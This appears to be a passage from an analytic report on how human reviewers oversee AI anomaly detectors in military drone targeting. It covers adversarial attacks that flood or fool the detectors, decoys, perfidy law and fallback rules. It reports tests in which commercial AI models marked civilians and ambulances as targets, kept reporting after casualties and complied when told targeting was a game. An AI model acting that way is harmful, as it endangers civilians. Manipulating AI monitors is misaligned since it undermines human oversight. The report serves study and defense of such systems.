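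Staggered launches bring fan-out close to the value given by the ideal formula. If each drone flies itself for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of manual control, launching one every 4 minutes lets a single operator handle six with no queue. Two drones could still arrive together if a headwind delays one. Anomaly alarms can come at any time, so an operator who also reviewed them would need more spare time.

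There is less public evidence on US ratios. The Pentagon has announced software that lets one operator control a mixed group of unmanned systems, according to *Pentagon Announces Development of Software to Control Drone Swarms* (2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The US military also plans to have an Autonomous Warfare Command operating by October 2027, and a November memo calls for guidance to the services on robotics careers. Vincent's account of the memo, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), mentions no operator ratio.

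All of these figures count vehicles, but a pilot who can guide five bombers to known coordinates may not be able to check five doubtful targets at once.

### Batching, triage and pooling

Batching alarms saves time when they share a background. Suppose 1.5 of the 4 minutes spent on each alarm go to learning about the area and what the drone has been doing. Five alarms from the same road would then take 14 minutes together instead of 20 separately. But alarms have to wait while a batch fills. The network produces one about every 7 minutes, so the first of five would wait almost half an hour for the last. Batching therefore makes most sense after a snowfall or a lost link, when alarms have already piled up.

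Triage puts the most consequential cases first. If 10% of alarms are urgent and the reviewer always takes those next, the average wait for urgent cases falls from 5.5 minutes to 2.5, while other cases wait 5.9. The benefit is much larger when the reviewer is busier. At a 95% load, urgent cases wait about 4 minutes and the others 84. Letting urgent cases interrupt a review would shorten their wait further, but the reviewer would have to return to the interrupted case afterward.

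The order in which reviewers take referrals should reflect the harm from delay as well as the anomaly score. A doubtful launcher identification needs prompt review if the target is on tonight's strike list, while a strange object that nobody plans to attack can usually wait. To keep the total harm from delay low, reviewers should rank cases by the harm per minute of waiting divided by the expected review time. A quick case can then go ahead of a slightly more serious one that would take much longer.

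Triage can fail if it relies on a label that the alarm has flagged as possibly wrong. Suppose an adversarial pattern makes the perception model label a launcher "truck." If trucks have low priority, the attack also sends the case to the back of the queue. Ranking each case by its most dangerous plausible label would reduce this problem, but it would also make more cases urgent.

Pooling reviewers lets whoever is free take the next case, so no case waits for one reviewer while another is idle. When two networks like the one in the example each have their own reviewer, the average wait is 5.5 minutes. If they share the two reviewers, the wait falls to about 2 minutes, and with four networks sharing four reviewers it is under 40 seconds. Each reviewer still does the same amount of work.

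Shared reviewers know each area less well. If this adds a minute to every review, the wait with four reviewers is about 2 minutes, still much shorter than 5.5, but each reviewer is busy 73% of the time. Pooling also helps less when the same snowstorm covers all four areas. Pooling seems the best of these three remedies for ordinary fluctuations, provided the links between sites work and reviewers can see local notes.

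### A second AI model as first reviewer

A second AI model could examine each flagged case and clear the easy ones. If it cleared 70% of the false alarms and wrongly cleared 5% of the true ones, human reviewers would receive about 69 alarms a day instead of 209, and 13% of them would be correct instead of 4.5%. The remaining cases would probably be harder, but even at 6 minutes each they would take up only 29% of one seat. However, the share of manipulated inputs reaching a person would fall from 95% to 90%.

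That loss could be much larger if both AI models have the same blind spots. In the RAND experiments described earlier, attacks designed against a substitute network kept most of their effect against a different one. If the enemy's pattern made the second model clear half of the true alarms, fewer than 5 of the day's 10 manipulated inputs would reach a person. The queue would also be slightly shorter, so anyone judging the system by waiting times would think it had improved.

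Tests from November 2026 give reasons for caution about giving this job to an obvious candidate, commercial models that can interpret images. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) describes tests in which the company asked such models to find targets in drone and satellite images. EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026) reports that the tests covered 14 models from eight developers.

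For the drone images, Vals AI built a fictional 3D battlefield set in eastern Ukraine, with soldiers, civilians, journalists and ambulances. The AI models often marked civilians, ambulances and surrendering or incapacitated soldiers as targets. In real satellite images of Minab, many also marked the elementary school that the United States had bombed in February.

In another exercise, the models reported whether people were visible below a drone. Strikes followed the positive reports, and the models then received images of the casualties. Most of the models continued reporting. A human reviewer is useful partly because they may stop and object when something has clearly gone wrong. These results suggest that developers cannot count on a commercial model to do the same.

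The wording of the request also affected the results. In *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds*, Terrill (2026) reports that about half of the models identified targets as soon as the testers asked, and almost all did when told that it was for a game. A developer would therefore have to test a model used as a first reviewer with the exact instructions it will use in the field. Every case that the model declines to examine goes back to the human queue.

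These tests do not show how often a commercial model would wrongly clear a flagged case. Vals AI studied whether models would help with targeting, and did not measure targeting accuracy or performance in real military workflows. Most of the drone images were artificial. Marking targets is also a different task from checking a label, and a model might do better when the question suggests that the label may be wrong. But a model that marks an ambulance as a target could also confirm a perception model's wrong label.

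A safer first step is to let the second model sort and group alarms without clearing any. If it does clear cases, it should clear only those where a mistake would do little harm, ideally using different evidence, such as a thermal image. People should also recheck a random sample of the cleared cases. Rechecking 5% would mean about 7 cases a day, or half an hour of work. If the model were clearing half of the true alarms, reviewers who recognized the manipulation would find an example about every four days, or about every six weeks if it were clearing only 5% of them.

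## Triggering caution on purpose to paralyze a system

Snow or a jammed link can overload reviewers by accident, but an enemy can also overload them on purpose. The argument that this could paralyze a cautious system has three premises:

1. The system holds back on inputs that look suspicious.
2. Making an object look suspicious is cheaper than finding out what it is.
3. Reviewers have limited time.

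If all three hold, an enemy can suppress the system without making it misclassify a target. A launcher crew doesn't need the perception model to label the launcher a truck if the launcher will be gone before anyone starts reviewing the case.

### How many suspicious objects it takes

In the running example, one continuously staffed seat can clear 360 alarms a day at 4 minutes each. If an enemy manipulates m of the 10,000 daily detections, the number of alarms is

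0.95m + 0.02(10,000 − m) = 200 + 0.93m

This reaches 360 when m is about 172.

| Manipulated objects | Alarms a day | Alarm precision | Effect on the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 209 | 4.5% | Average wait of 5.5 minutes |
| 108 | 300 | 34% | Average wait of 20 minutes |
| 172 | 360 | 45% | No spare time left |
| 500 | 665 | 71% | Backlog grows by about 305 a day |

With 500 manipulated objects, the anomaly detector would seem far better if judged by its precision, but the reviewer can open only 360 cases a day, 54% of the number arriving. After three days the backlog would be about 915 cases, or 61 hours of work. The enemy may need only 108 objects, which are enough to make the average wait 20 minutes, and a mobile launcher can leave in that time.

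Lowering the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.1% would raise the saturation point from 172 objects to about 369. A second seat would raise it to about 559, but staffing it would take at least four more people. Raising the detection rate makes flooding slightly easier, because the detector flags more of the objects the enemy wants flagged.

With 500 manipulated objects, the other 9,335 detections raise no alarm and go through as usual, so "paralyze" overstates the effect on the rest of the network. To benefit, the enemy has to get its real launchers into the queue too, for example by painting them like the dummies. If 10 of the 500 objects are real launchers, the detector flags nine or ten of them, and the reviewer opens about five on the first day.

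### Whether the premises hold

Whether caution makes a system hold back depends on the mission. A surveillance system can still show a label with a warning beside it, but a strike system that waits for a reviewer gives the target a useful delay. Air defense crews have good reason to fire at doubtful objects, so an enemy who creates doubt there makes them waste ammunition rather than hold their fire.

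A decoy often costs the enemy more money than the review it triggers costs the defender. Four minutes of an analyst's time costs a few dollars, far less than a full-size plywood launcher. Paint gives the enemy a better return because one paint job can trigger many reviews. If painting a truck takes an hour and the detector flags the truck once a day, the four-minute reviews will add up to an hour after 15 days. The enemy's main advantage is that it can choose when to use up reviewers' time, such as during the first hours of an offensive.

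Radio deception can require almost no resources. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Maurin (2026) describes pretending over the radio to be in a trench near Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine, and calling for help. Two minutes later, a Ukrainian drone spotted two Russian soldiers coming out of a bunker to check. The call took up their time and revealed that they held the trench. An enemy could similarly learn how a surveillance network reacts by showing it something odd and timing the response.

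As for the third premise, reviewing time is limited, but reviewers can speed up. A reviewer who has seen a hundred trucks with the same stripes will probably need less than 4 minutes for the next one. At 2 minutes each, one seat could clear 720 cases a day, more than the 665 in the flood, although hurried reviewers might miss a real launcher among the dummies. Developers can also retrain the software on the new pattern. Flooding therefore probably works best before reviewers and developers have adapted.

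An enemy can trigger restraint with underconfidence attacks, mass decoys or false signs of protected status. These methods work differently, and the kind of evidence for each differs too.

### Making correct labels look doubtful

An underconfidence attack lowers the perception model's confidence until the system abstains or refers the case. In their first study of attacks on uncertainty, Ledda and colleagues classified this as a threat to availability, meaning it makes a system unusable rather than wrong. Their example was a doctor having to recheck tumor scans unnecessarily, but they tested only overconfidence attacks. Their later work describes earlier experiments in which Galil and El-Yaniv lowered confidence in correct labels and raised it in wrong ones. The labels stayed the same, so a user would not notice the attack.

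*Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) sets out the calculation for images. Its software searches for faint noise that lowers the model's highest confidence as far as possible while keeping the label correct. If the classes are launcher, truck and tank, confidence in a correct "launcher" label can fall to just above 33%, barely ahead of the other two.

Lowering a softmax classifier's confidence enough to trigger a handoff should be no harder than causing a wrong label. If an attacker gradually strengthens a pattern that eventually changes the label from "launcher" to "truck," the top two labels must tie at some point, and neither can then have more than 50% confidence. Any pattern that can cause a wrong label therefore has a weaker version that brings confidence down to 50% or less. If the system refers everything below 95% confidence to a human, an even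 weaker version may be enough.

Ledda and colleagues found that adversarial training limits both underconfidence and overconfidence attacks. However, it also causes extra referrals, which would leave reviewers with less spare time.

An attacker can also target the anomaly detector instead of the model's confidence. The most detailed experiments, in *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025), use text, not images. Rusert imagines a website that classifies posts automatically, checks them with an attack detector and sends flagged posts to a human moderator. His software looks for the word that most affects the classifier's answer and inserts a new word beside it, chosen so that the detector reports an attack but the classifier still gives the correct label.

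Rusert tested three detectors on news articles and movie reviews. The attack lowered their accuracy by 20 to 71 percentage points on average, depending on the detector and the texts. In one test, a detector wrongly flagged 8% of movie reviews before the attack and 78% after it. The classifier's accuracy rose from 95% to 99% because the software rejected any word that would have caused a wrong label.

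Three people then saw the classifier's and detector's outputs and judged whether each text had been attacked. Their majority judgment matched the detector's output on 87% of untouched texts, 67% of texts altered by an ordinary attack and 41% of Rusert's texts. Rusert's attack may therefore harm a system both by adding cases to review and by making people doubt the detector, although this evidence comes from only three people and 120 texts.

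Rusert counts these alarms as false because the classifier labeled the texts correctly. But someone had altered the texts, so one could equally call the alarms correct. In the running example, they count as correct, so precision rises during a flood.

As a simple remedy, Rusert ignored the detector's alarm if the classifier was more than about 90% confident. This raised one detector's average accuracy on his texts from 35% to 83% but lowered its accuracy on ordinary attacks from 97% to 89%. Retraining another detector on his texts raised its accuracy by only 5 to 9 points. But the confidence check discards alarms about confident labels, so an attacker could use an overconfidence attack to avoid a referral.

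These results don't show that a launcher crew could do the same. Rusert's software could query both the classifier and the detector and get their scores, which a crew painting its launcher can't do. But the crew may not need that access, because making the launcher look strange takes much less precision than making the classifier give it one particular wrong label.

### Decoy drones over Ukraine

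Russia has used decoys on a very large scale since 2024. Its cheap Gerbera and Parodiya drones, made of foam and wood, carry a lens that strengthens their radar echo. According to Maurin, they look enough like armed Shahed drones on radar for defenders to treat them as threats.

Estimates of the decoys' share are fairly consistent:

- In October 2025, a Ukrainian Air Force spokesman put it at about 40%, according to Ukrinform's *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones*.
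- In December 2025, Russia launched 5,131 drones, of which 3,065 were strike drones and the other 40% were decoys, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*.
- In April 2026, it launched 6,583, of which 4,335 were strike drones, according to the institute's *Monthly Analysis Of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine*. If the rest were decoys, their share was 34%.

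Russia planned to build about 60,000 attack drones and 50,000 decoys in 2026, according to Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month*. A Gerbera decoy costs $2,000 to $3,000, and a Shahed attack drone costs $50,000 to $70,000.

At these prices, decoys don't have to work very well to be worthwhile. The 2,066 decoys launched in December 2025 would have cost about $5 million, enough for roughly 86 more Shaheds. About 28% of strike drones hit something that month, so 86 more would have produced about 24 more hits. The decoys were therefore the better purchase if they helped at least 24 of the 3,065 strike drones, less than 1%, get through. Nobody has published how many they helped.

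Decoys can also force defenders to spend more than the attacker. Maurin puts the price of a Western surface-to-air interceptor at several hundred thousand to several million dollars. Ukraine responded with interceptor drones such as the Sting, which costs $2,500, about the same as a Gerbera decoy.

*A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that the interceptors had destroyed more than 3,500 drones by May 2026 and that Russian attacks then declined. Russia answered with faster, jet-powered drones, launching about 350 in June and 1,500 in July. In October it launched more than 4,000 jet-powered and 4,740 propeller-driven drones, according to *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks* (Rushton, 2026).

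Results from late November suggest that the drones' speed is now a bigger problem than their numbers. In one week, Ukraine shot down 77% of the jet-powered drones and neutralized 91% of the others, including decoys (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*). Jets made up nearly four fifths of the drones that got through (about 255 jets and 70 others).

Russia has made it riskier for defenders to save interceptors by ignoring decoys. Ukraine's military intelligence agency says a new version of the Gerbera decoy, the Gerbera-2, carries a 25-kilogram warhead, Rushton reports. Suppose an armed Gerbera does $100,000 of damage if nobody stops it, and stopping any Gerbera takes one $2,500 interceptor. Shooting at every Gerbera then costs less than ignoring them all if more than 2.5% are armed.

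None of this is evidence that decoys can paralyze an anomaly detector. Ukrainian air defenses fired at the decoys rather than holding back, and they ran short of interceptors, not reviewing time. A convincing decoy may not raise an alarm, so an enemy who wants to flood a referral queue would do better with crude, strange-looking decoys, which are also cheaper.

Maurin thinks that deception should target the whole automated chain of sensing, classification and decision. He has a commercial interest, since his company, Fog Defence, develops decoys, but he acknowledges that the effect on automated classifiers is "my proposal, not an observed result", and that not every targeting chain is automated. He thinks that even a decoy that fails to deceive will use up some analyst attention or computing capacity before it is rejected. He also expects a new decoy to work only for a limited time, because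 developers can train a classifier on confirmed examples.

Other armed forces are also interested in deception. *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that it is becoming a primary task for uncrewed vehicles in the US Army's new concept of operations.

### False signs of protection

An enemy can also make a system hold fire by imitating something the law protects. The enemy doesn't need to flood the system, and the anomaly detector may not raise an alert because everything looks normal.

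The Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), by Samuel White, Jonathan Kwik and Dora Velenczei, begins with an invented example. A surveillance system detects a convoy that sends humanitarian transponder codes, moves like a medical evacuation and matches a register of protected vehicles. The system recommends holding fire, and a weapons platform accepts the recommendation. Minutes later the convoy, which consists of unmanned vehicles, launches armed drones and causes casualties.

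Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy, which means leading the adversary to trust that the law requires protection, with the intent to betray that trust. Feigning surrender is a standard example. The United States and Israel are not parties to the treaty and dispute how much harm the rule covers.

The article on perfidy refers to an adversary's confidence and belief, and software has neither. An earlier analysis by Kwik, which White and colleagues cite, raises the possibility of a gap in the law, because deceiving only an algorithm may not count as perfidy if perfidy requires deceiving a person.

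White and colleagues reject that reading. They argue that the prohibition exists to keep signals of protection reliable, whether a person or a machine receives them. In their view, software that classifies a vehicle as protected and therefore suppresses an otherwise lawful attack has relied on the signal in the sense relevant to the prohibition. They limit their claim to cases in which people deliberately design or use a system to exploit that restraint and cause human harm.

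They support this with what they call a compliance paradox. The more faithfully an army's software respects protected status, the more it exposes that army to an enemy who fakes the status. If the law allowed such fakes, armies would have an incentive to build software that ignores signals of protection, which would put real ambulances in greater danger. This is a good argument for a prohibition, but it is less persuasive as an interpretation of the existing treaty, since a state could accept every step and still say the treaty needs an amendment.

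The treaty permits ruses, such as camouflage and decoys, because they don't claim legal protection. The table shows roughly where the line falls.

| Conduct | Likely legal position |
|---|---|
| Using plywood launchers, zebra paint or decoy drones | Lawful ruse |
| Making a military truck look civilian, only to avoid attack | Probably lawful, by analogy with Kwik and Wiese on cyber defense |
| Painting a red cross on a launcher | Unlawful, even if it deceives and harms nobody |
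| Sending medical codes, then killing soldiers whose software held fire | Perfidy according to White and colleagues, but open to dispute if only software was deceived |
| Sending apparent noise that the software reads as "medical convoy," then killing | As above, and even less settled because there was no recognizable signal |

The second and third rows draw on the Lieber Institute's 2025 article by Kwik and Adriaan Wiese. *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* explains that the ban on misusing protective emblems is absolute, unlike the ban on perfidy, which depends on intent. A crew that puts a red cross on its launcher only to hide it, and never fires, has probably not committed perfidy but has still broken the law.

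For the last row, White and colleagues follow Kwik in treating intent and knowledge as decisive. Proof that someone engineered a signal to look like noise to people and like an ambulance to software would be strong evidence of intent. But investigators might need access to the enemy's system to get that proof, and a state could claim that its software had learned the trick by itself.

That excuse has some basis. Kwik and Wiese describe a cyber defense program that learns by trial and error to minimize attacks on its network. If attackers usually leave the Red Cross alone, the program may learn to imitate a Red Cross system without anyone telling it to. They argue that this would breach the ban on misusing emblems even if the operators did not foresee it.

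A prohibition won't stop an enemy who is willing to break it, so Kwik and Wiese also recommend a technical remedy. The International Committee of the Red Cross has developed a digital emblem for computer systems, with a certificate that others can verify and is very hard to fake. A similar certificate for vehicles would make false medical codes harder to use, though an enemy could capture a real ambulance along with its certificate. A missing certificate could not justify an attack, because an ambulance is protected whether or not its transmitter works.

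Without reliable certificates, the cautious choice is to have a person check vehicles whose medical status is in doubt. In the running example, 50 such checks a day would raise the referral load from 58% to 72%. Faking protected status can therefore add to the review queue even after the fakes stop working.

### What limits the enemy's gain

At the price of a Gerbera, flooding a system with 500 decoys would cost at least $1 million, and somebody would have to transport them and set them up. The extra alarms would also alert commanders that something was happening. If alarms arrive at random, the daily count in the running example will usually stay within about 30 of 209. Sixty extra painted objects would add about 56 alarms, a clear increase unless it had snowed. Commanders could then send more drones to the area, though they would not know which objects mattered.

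Software can also keep following a flagged object without deciding what it is. If a launcher waits six hours in the queue while a drone watches it, the enemy has gained six hours, but the launcher has not escaped. This takes few drones when the objects are parked close together, because one camera can cover many of them. Following three hundred vehicles driving in different directions would take far more drones than most units have.

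A referral budget can stop a flood of alarms in one place from using up the review time needed elsewhere. Suppose 490 of the 500 manipulated objects are on one road, where they cause about 465 alarms, and the rest of the network produces 200. If the reviewer can check 360 alarms a day and takes them in no particular order, each alarm has a 54% chance of being reviewed that day. If 200 of those reviews are reserved for the rest of the network, the reviewer can check every alarm there and 34% of those on the road.

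The reviewer should choose the cases on that road at random. If the queue always puts the lowest anomaly scores last, an enemy who works this out can make its real launchers score low and its dummies score high. With random choice, a launcher that the detector flags every day has a 34% chance of being reviewed each day, and only a 28% chance of going three days without a review. Budgets depend on sensible categories, and if an enemy spreads its dummies evenly over the whole network, there is no quiet area left to protect.

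### A model in which abstaining deters manipulation

The replies so far are ways to limit the damage. *When In Doubt, Abstain* (Alkarmi, Huang and Liu, 2025) argues that abstaining can also discourage people from manipulating a classifier. In the paper's model, a decision maker announces a rule, and agents then decide whether to change their appearance to get a positive decision.

To put their main example in military terms, suppose that software scores every vehicle from −2 to 2 and treats those above zero as protected ambulances. The true scores are spread evenly, and every vehicle with a negative true score is a launcher. A successful disguise is worth 1 to the crew, and changing the score by a distance s costs γs². The crew will therefore change it by at most

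K = 1/√γ

Let K be 1. Without abstention, launchers with scores between −1 and 0 are disguised just enough to reach zero. These launchers make up a quarter of all vehicles, so if each error adds 1 to the loss, the average loss is 0.25.

Now suppose the software abstains on every score between −1 and 1. A launcher would have to raise its score by more than one unit to reach 1 and pass as an ambulance, so no crew tries. The software still abstains on launchers between −1 and 0. If each abstention counts as a loss of 0.3, the average loss is a quarter of that, or 0.075. Real ambulances with scores between 0 and 1 have to improve their appearance to avoid an abstention, but the model doesn't count this as a loss to the decision maker.

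Alkarmi and colleagues prove that the best abstention rule never increases the decision maker's loss. Never abstaining is one of the available rules, so the best rule can't be worse than that. Abstention is less certain to deter manipulation. If disguise is so easy that K is 3, the average amount of manipulation by launchers rises from 0.5 to 0.625, although the decision maker's loss still falls.

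The model relies on several assumptions:

- The decision maker commits to a rule, and the agents know it.
- The classifier is fixed and has only two classes. The worked example also uses a single score with an even spread.
- Every abstention costs the same, however many there are.
- Agents benefit only if the classifier accepts them. An abstention is worth nothing to them.

The third assumption removes the queue that a flood is meant to overload. In the example with K = 1, if a backlog raised the penalty for abstaining above 0.5, the best range for abstaining would shrink from ±1 to ±0.5. Disguise would then become worthwhile again for some launchers.

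The fourth assumption fits even less well when the enemy wants to paralyze the system. If the system holds fire whenever it abstains, a launcher only has to look ambiguous. In the same example without abstention, half of the launchers, those with scores between −1 and 0, can escape. If the system abstains between −1 and 1, those launchers escape without any disguise, and all the others can reach the edge of that range by changing their scores by at most 1. Every launcher can then avoid a strike, at least until somebody reviews the case. Abstaining can deter the crew or help it, depending on what the system does while the case awaits review.

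## What the system should do when no reviewer is available in time

A referred case can reach its deadline with no decision because the queue is too long or jamming has cut the link. The fallback action is what the system does then. Every system has one, even if nobody chose it. For example, software that waits for an answer will hold fire until the launcher drives away, the missile arrives or the drone runs out of fuel.

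"Do nothing" can also mean several things, such as flying home or continuing to watch, which are both ways of holding fire. Take the earlier losses for a parked launcher, 100 for striking something that isn't a target and 10 for letting a real one go, and suppose the object is 90% likely to be a launcher. Striking has an expected loss of 0.1 × 100 = 10, and flying home has an expected loss of 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the drone keeps watching, and there is a 20% chance that the launcher leaves before a reviewer is free, the expected loss is 0.9 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.8, plus the flight time and the later review. In this example, flying home has several times the expected loss of continuing to watch.

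### A strike that can wait

The attacker in an offensive strike can usually postpone the decision, and the system has several ways to do that.

| Fallback action | When it helps | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Keep tracking | The target is in view and the drone has fuel | Ties up a drone |
| Loiter at a distance | Air defenses threaten the drone, or the link may come back | The drone may lose sight of the target |
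| Reposition | Another angle or sensor could settle the doubt | Takes time, and may not expose a good decoy |
| Return | Fuel is low or the permission to strike has expired | The target may escape |
| Engage only pre-approved classes | Waiting would probably cost lives | A wrong label leads directly to a wrongful strike |

Designers can combine these options into a sequence. If nobody reviews the launcher beside the road, the drone could watch it for 10 minutes, then fly around to view it from the other side. When fuel runs low, the drone could hand the task over to another drone or return. A reviewer who becomes free can step in at any point.

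The last row is different because it allows the system to fire. A list of approved classes offers little protection when the label itself is in doubt. If an anomaly detector has flagged a "launcher" as possibly manipulated, having launchers on the list doesn't settle whether the system should fire. Such a list makes more sense for objects the detector hasn't flagged.

### A ship under missile attack

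A missile flying at 300 m/s that comes over the horizon 27 kilometers from a ship will arrive in 90 seconds. If the radar needs 15 seconds to establish a track and an interceptor needs 20 seconds to reach the missile, 55 seconds remain for a decision. That barely covers the 45-second review described earlier. At 900 m/s, the missile would arrive in 30 seconds, which leaves no time for a review.

In the earlier example of a possible missile, firing at something harmless has a loss of 20, and ignoring a real attack has a loss of 100. If the object is 50% likely to be a missile, the expected loss is 50 for holding fire and 10 for firing. Holding fire is therefore the riskier fallback here, unless friendly aircraft may be nearby.

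Air defense crews can deal with this by switching on a supervised automatic mode before an attack. They set criteria in advance, such as a sector, a range of speeds and a course toward the ship, and the system engages anything that meets them unless an operator stops it. Most of the human judgment goes into choosing the criteria and deciding when to switch the mode on, because a veto is little use if the operator has only a few seconds to use it. As the Patriot cases showed, the system can misclassify a friendly aircraft, so reliable data on friendly positions probably matter more than the veto.

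The right response to an anomaly flag is less obvious in this mode. If every flag stops the system from firing, an enemy has a reason to build missiles that trigger flags. But the anomaly detector is useless if its flags have no effect when an error could kill a friendly crew. One compromise is to respond in stages. The ship could jam the object's sensors or launch decoys immediately, since these do little harm to a friendly aircraft, and hold the interceptor until the last moment it could still work. If nobody has decided by then, the object's measured speed and course are probably a better basis for firing than a label already flagged as unreliable.

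### A drone that has lost its link

Most of today's drones fall out of the sky or drift off course when they lose the link to their operators, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a mid-2026 CSIS paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande. More capable drones can keep operating, and Noah Tan gives several examples in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American drone that destroys itself when it attacks, could keep pursuing a selected target after losing contact. In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, operators selected the final targets at Russian airfields, and the drones could adjust their flight paths after losing the signal.

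Continuing without a reviewer is easiest to defend when a person chose the target and it can't have changed much since. If the link fails five seconds before a drone hits a parked bomber, the operator's approval is still current. Approval of a moving target goes out of date quickly. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones against a particular tank formation spotted by aerial reconnaissance 20 minutes earlier. The formation has broken up by the time the swarm arrives, and it is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt for the tanks one by one. At 30 km/h, a tank can travel 10 kilometers in 20 minutes, so the search area could cover 314 square kilometers or more, and the drones might find vehicles there that nobody approved as targets.

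A drone could therefore continue after losing its link only if

- an operator selected this particular target
- the tracker has followed it without a break since then
- the anomaly detector has raised no new flag
- the drone is still within the time and area that the operator approved.

If any condition fails, the drone could climb or move away to regain the link, and then return.

These conditions make the drone less effective militarily. Enemies tend to jam the areas around things they value, so the drone will often lose contact where the targets are. Because this restraint is predictable, the enemy can exploit it by using jammers to send drones home.

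### What the rules require

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires testing to give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits its commanders and operators intended. A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. If no operator can answer, it must therefore end the engagement.

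This rule applies only to a weapon that can't stay within its limits, and it doesn't mention low confidence or anomaly scores. An unresolved flag would end an attack only if someone wrote that condition into the limits. The directive also excludes unarmed platforms, so it would not cover a drone that only watches and reports.

The directive also doesn't treat holding fire as automatically safe. It counts the effects of jamming, spoofing and decoys as possible causes of failure, but states that minimizing failure doesn't mean "never engaging targets." Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Operator-supervised systems that defend crewed ships or bases against urgent or massed attacks are exempt from this review if they target equipment and not people, but they still need ordinary approval and testing.

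A weapon's fallback action can change which of these categories it belongs to. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, and under the directive, a type of target, such as a model of tank, is not a specific group. A drone whose fallback is to attack any launcher of a certain model would therefore count as autonomous and normally need the senior review, even if an operator chooses its targets whenever the link works.

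The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that, if communications failed, they would not select and engage targets that an authorized operator had not already selected. The 2023 version omits this rule. The omission probably changes less than it seems to, because a drone that chose new targets by itself would still not count as semi-autonomous. But designers no longer have an explicit instruction about what a drone must not do when it loses its link.

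International law adds a duty to stop an attack in some cases. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

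An anomaly flag alone seldom makes any of this "apparent." Most alarms are false when attacks on the system are rare, and even a correct alarm may concern a real launcher under a strange pattern. The duty to verify is more relevant. If a reviewer could look at the case within an hour and the target isn't going anywhere, it is hard to argue that an attacker who strikes without waiting has done everything feasible. A ship's crew with 30 seconds left can do very little more. If the link to a drone is lost, it may become apparent to people at headquarters that civilians are in danger when they can no longer stop the drone. A planner who expects jamming should take that into account before launch.

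The United Kingdom is a party to the treaty. Its Ministry of Defence also has a general directive on dependable AI, JSP 936 (2024), which covers all defense uses of AI, not only weapons. The directive assigns responsibility for AI risks and requires teams to manage them over a system's life. It largely leaves the choice of fallback for a particular weapon to the people who build and approve that weapon, but it gives them a reason to record why they made that choice.

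### The revision ordered in June 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and then review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) called for an update that respects the chain of command and keeps pace with AI, in line with a wider policy of faster adoption. It also called for AI that is "controllable," meaning that people can monitor what it does and take corrective action, but it set no rule for fallback actions.

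The deadline was September 3. As of early December, no updated directive appears to be public, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version. The Pentagon may have finished the update without releasing it.

Some signs suggest the direction it could take. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, an earlier Pentagon order required AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models and implied that the department would reassess its existing restraints. Outside experts want clearer definitions. Just Security recommends explaining how tightly an operator has to define a target group, which would help settle the case of the scattered tanks. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that selects targets and directs other weapons. That definition could bring the fallback settings of a targeting network under the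 directive, even if each drone still waits for an order.

The Senate's version of the annual defense bill would forbid the military to use AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment," but it does not define that phrase, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported in June. The bill would also require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons, which could give outsiders their first real evidence of how fallbacks perform.

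The directive defines autonomous weapons as those that can select and engage targets without further operator input, and sets out how to get them approved. It doesn't require a human in the loop, although a Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop."

### Whether doubt should mean holding fire

Critics of autonomous weapons think existing restraints are too weak. Human Rights Watch (2023) said the current directive does not adequately address the ethical, legal and security risks, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that a growing number of states and organizations want regulation or a ban. Senator Ruben Gallego told NOTUS that taking humans out of these decisions makes it easier to kill people, and therefore easier to go to war. In his letter to the Pentagon, Gallego (2026) asked whether its autonomous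 warfare group has staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm.

The case for holding fire in offensive strikes is strong. A wrongful strike cannot be undone, whereas a missed launcher may turn up again. Holding fire also gives commanders a reason to fix a shortage of reviewers, because the shortage causes them to miss targets. If the system strikes when time runs out, a shortage leads to more strikes, and the attacking side does not suffer from it.

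On the other side, CSIS warns that "Indefinite caution is not a neutral posture." Bondar and Mande argue that Russia is learning from autonomous systems in combat, and that the United States can't keep up by deliberating. Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that policy has to account for what adversaries are doing. In War on the Rocks, a former member of the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive complains that myths about it have become barriers to greater autonomy, because many people in the Pentagon wrongly believed it banned autonomous weapons.

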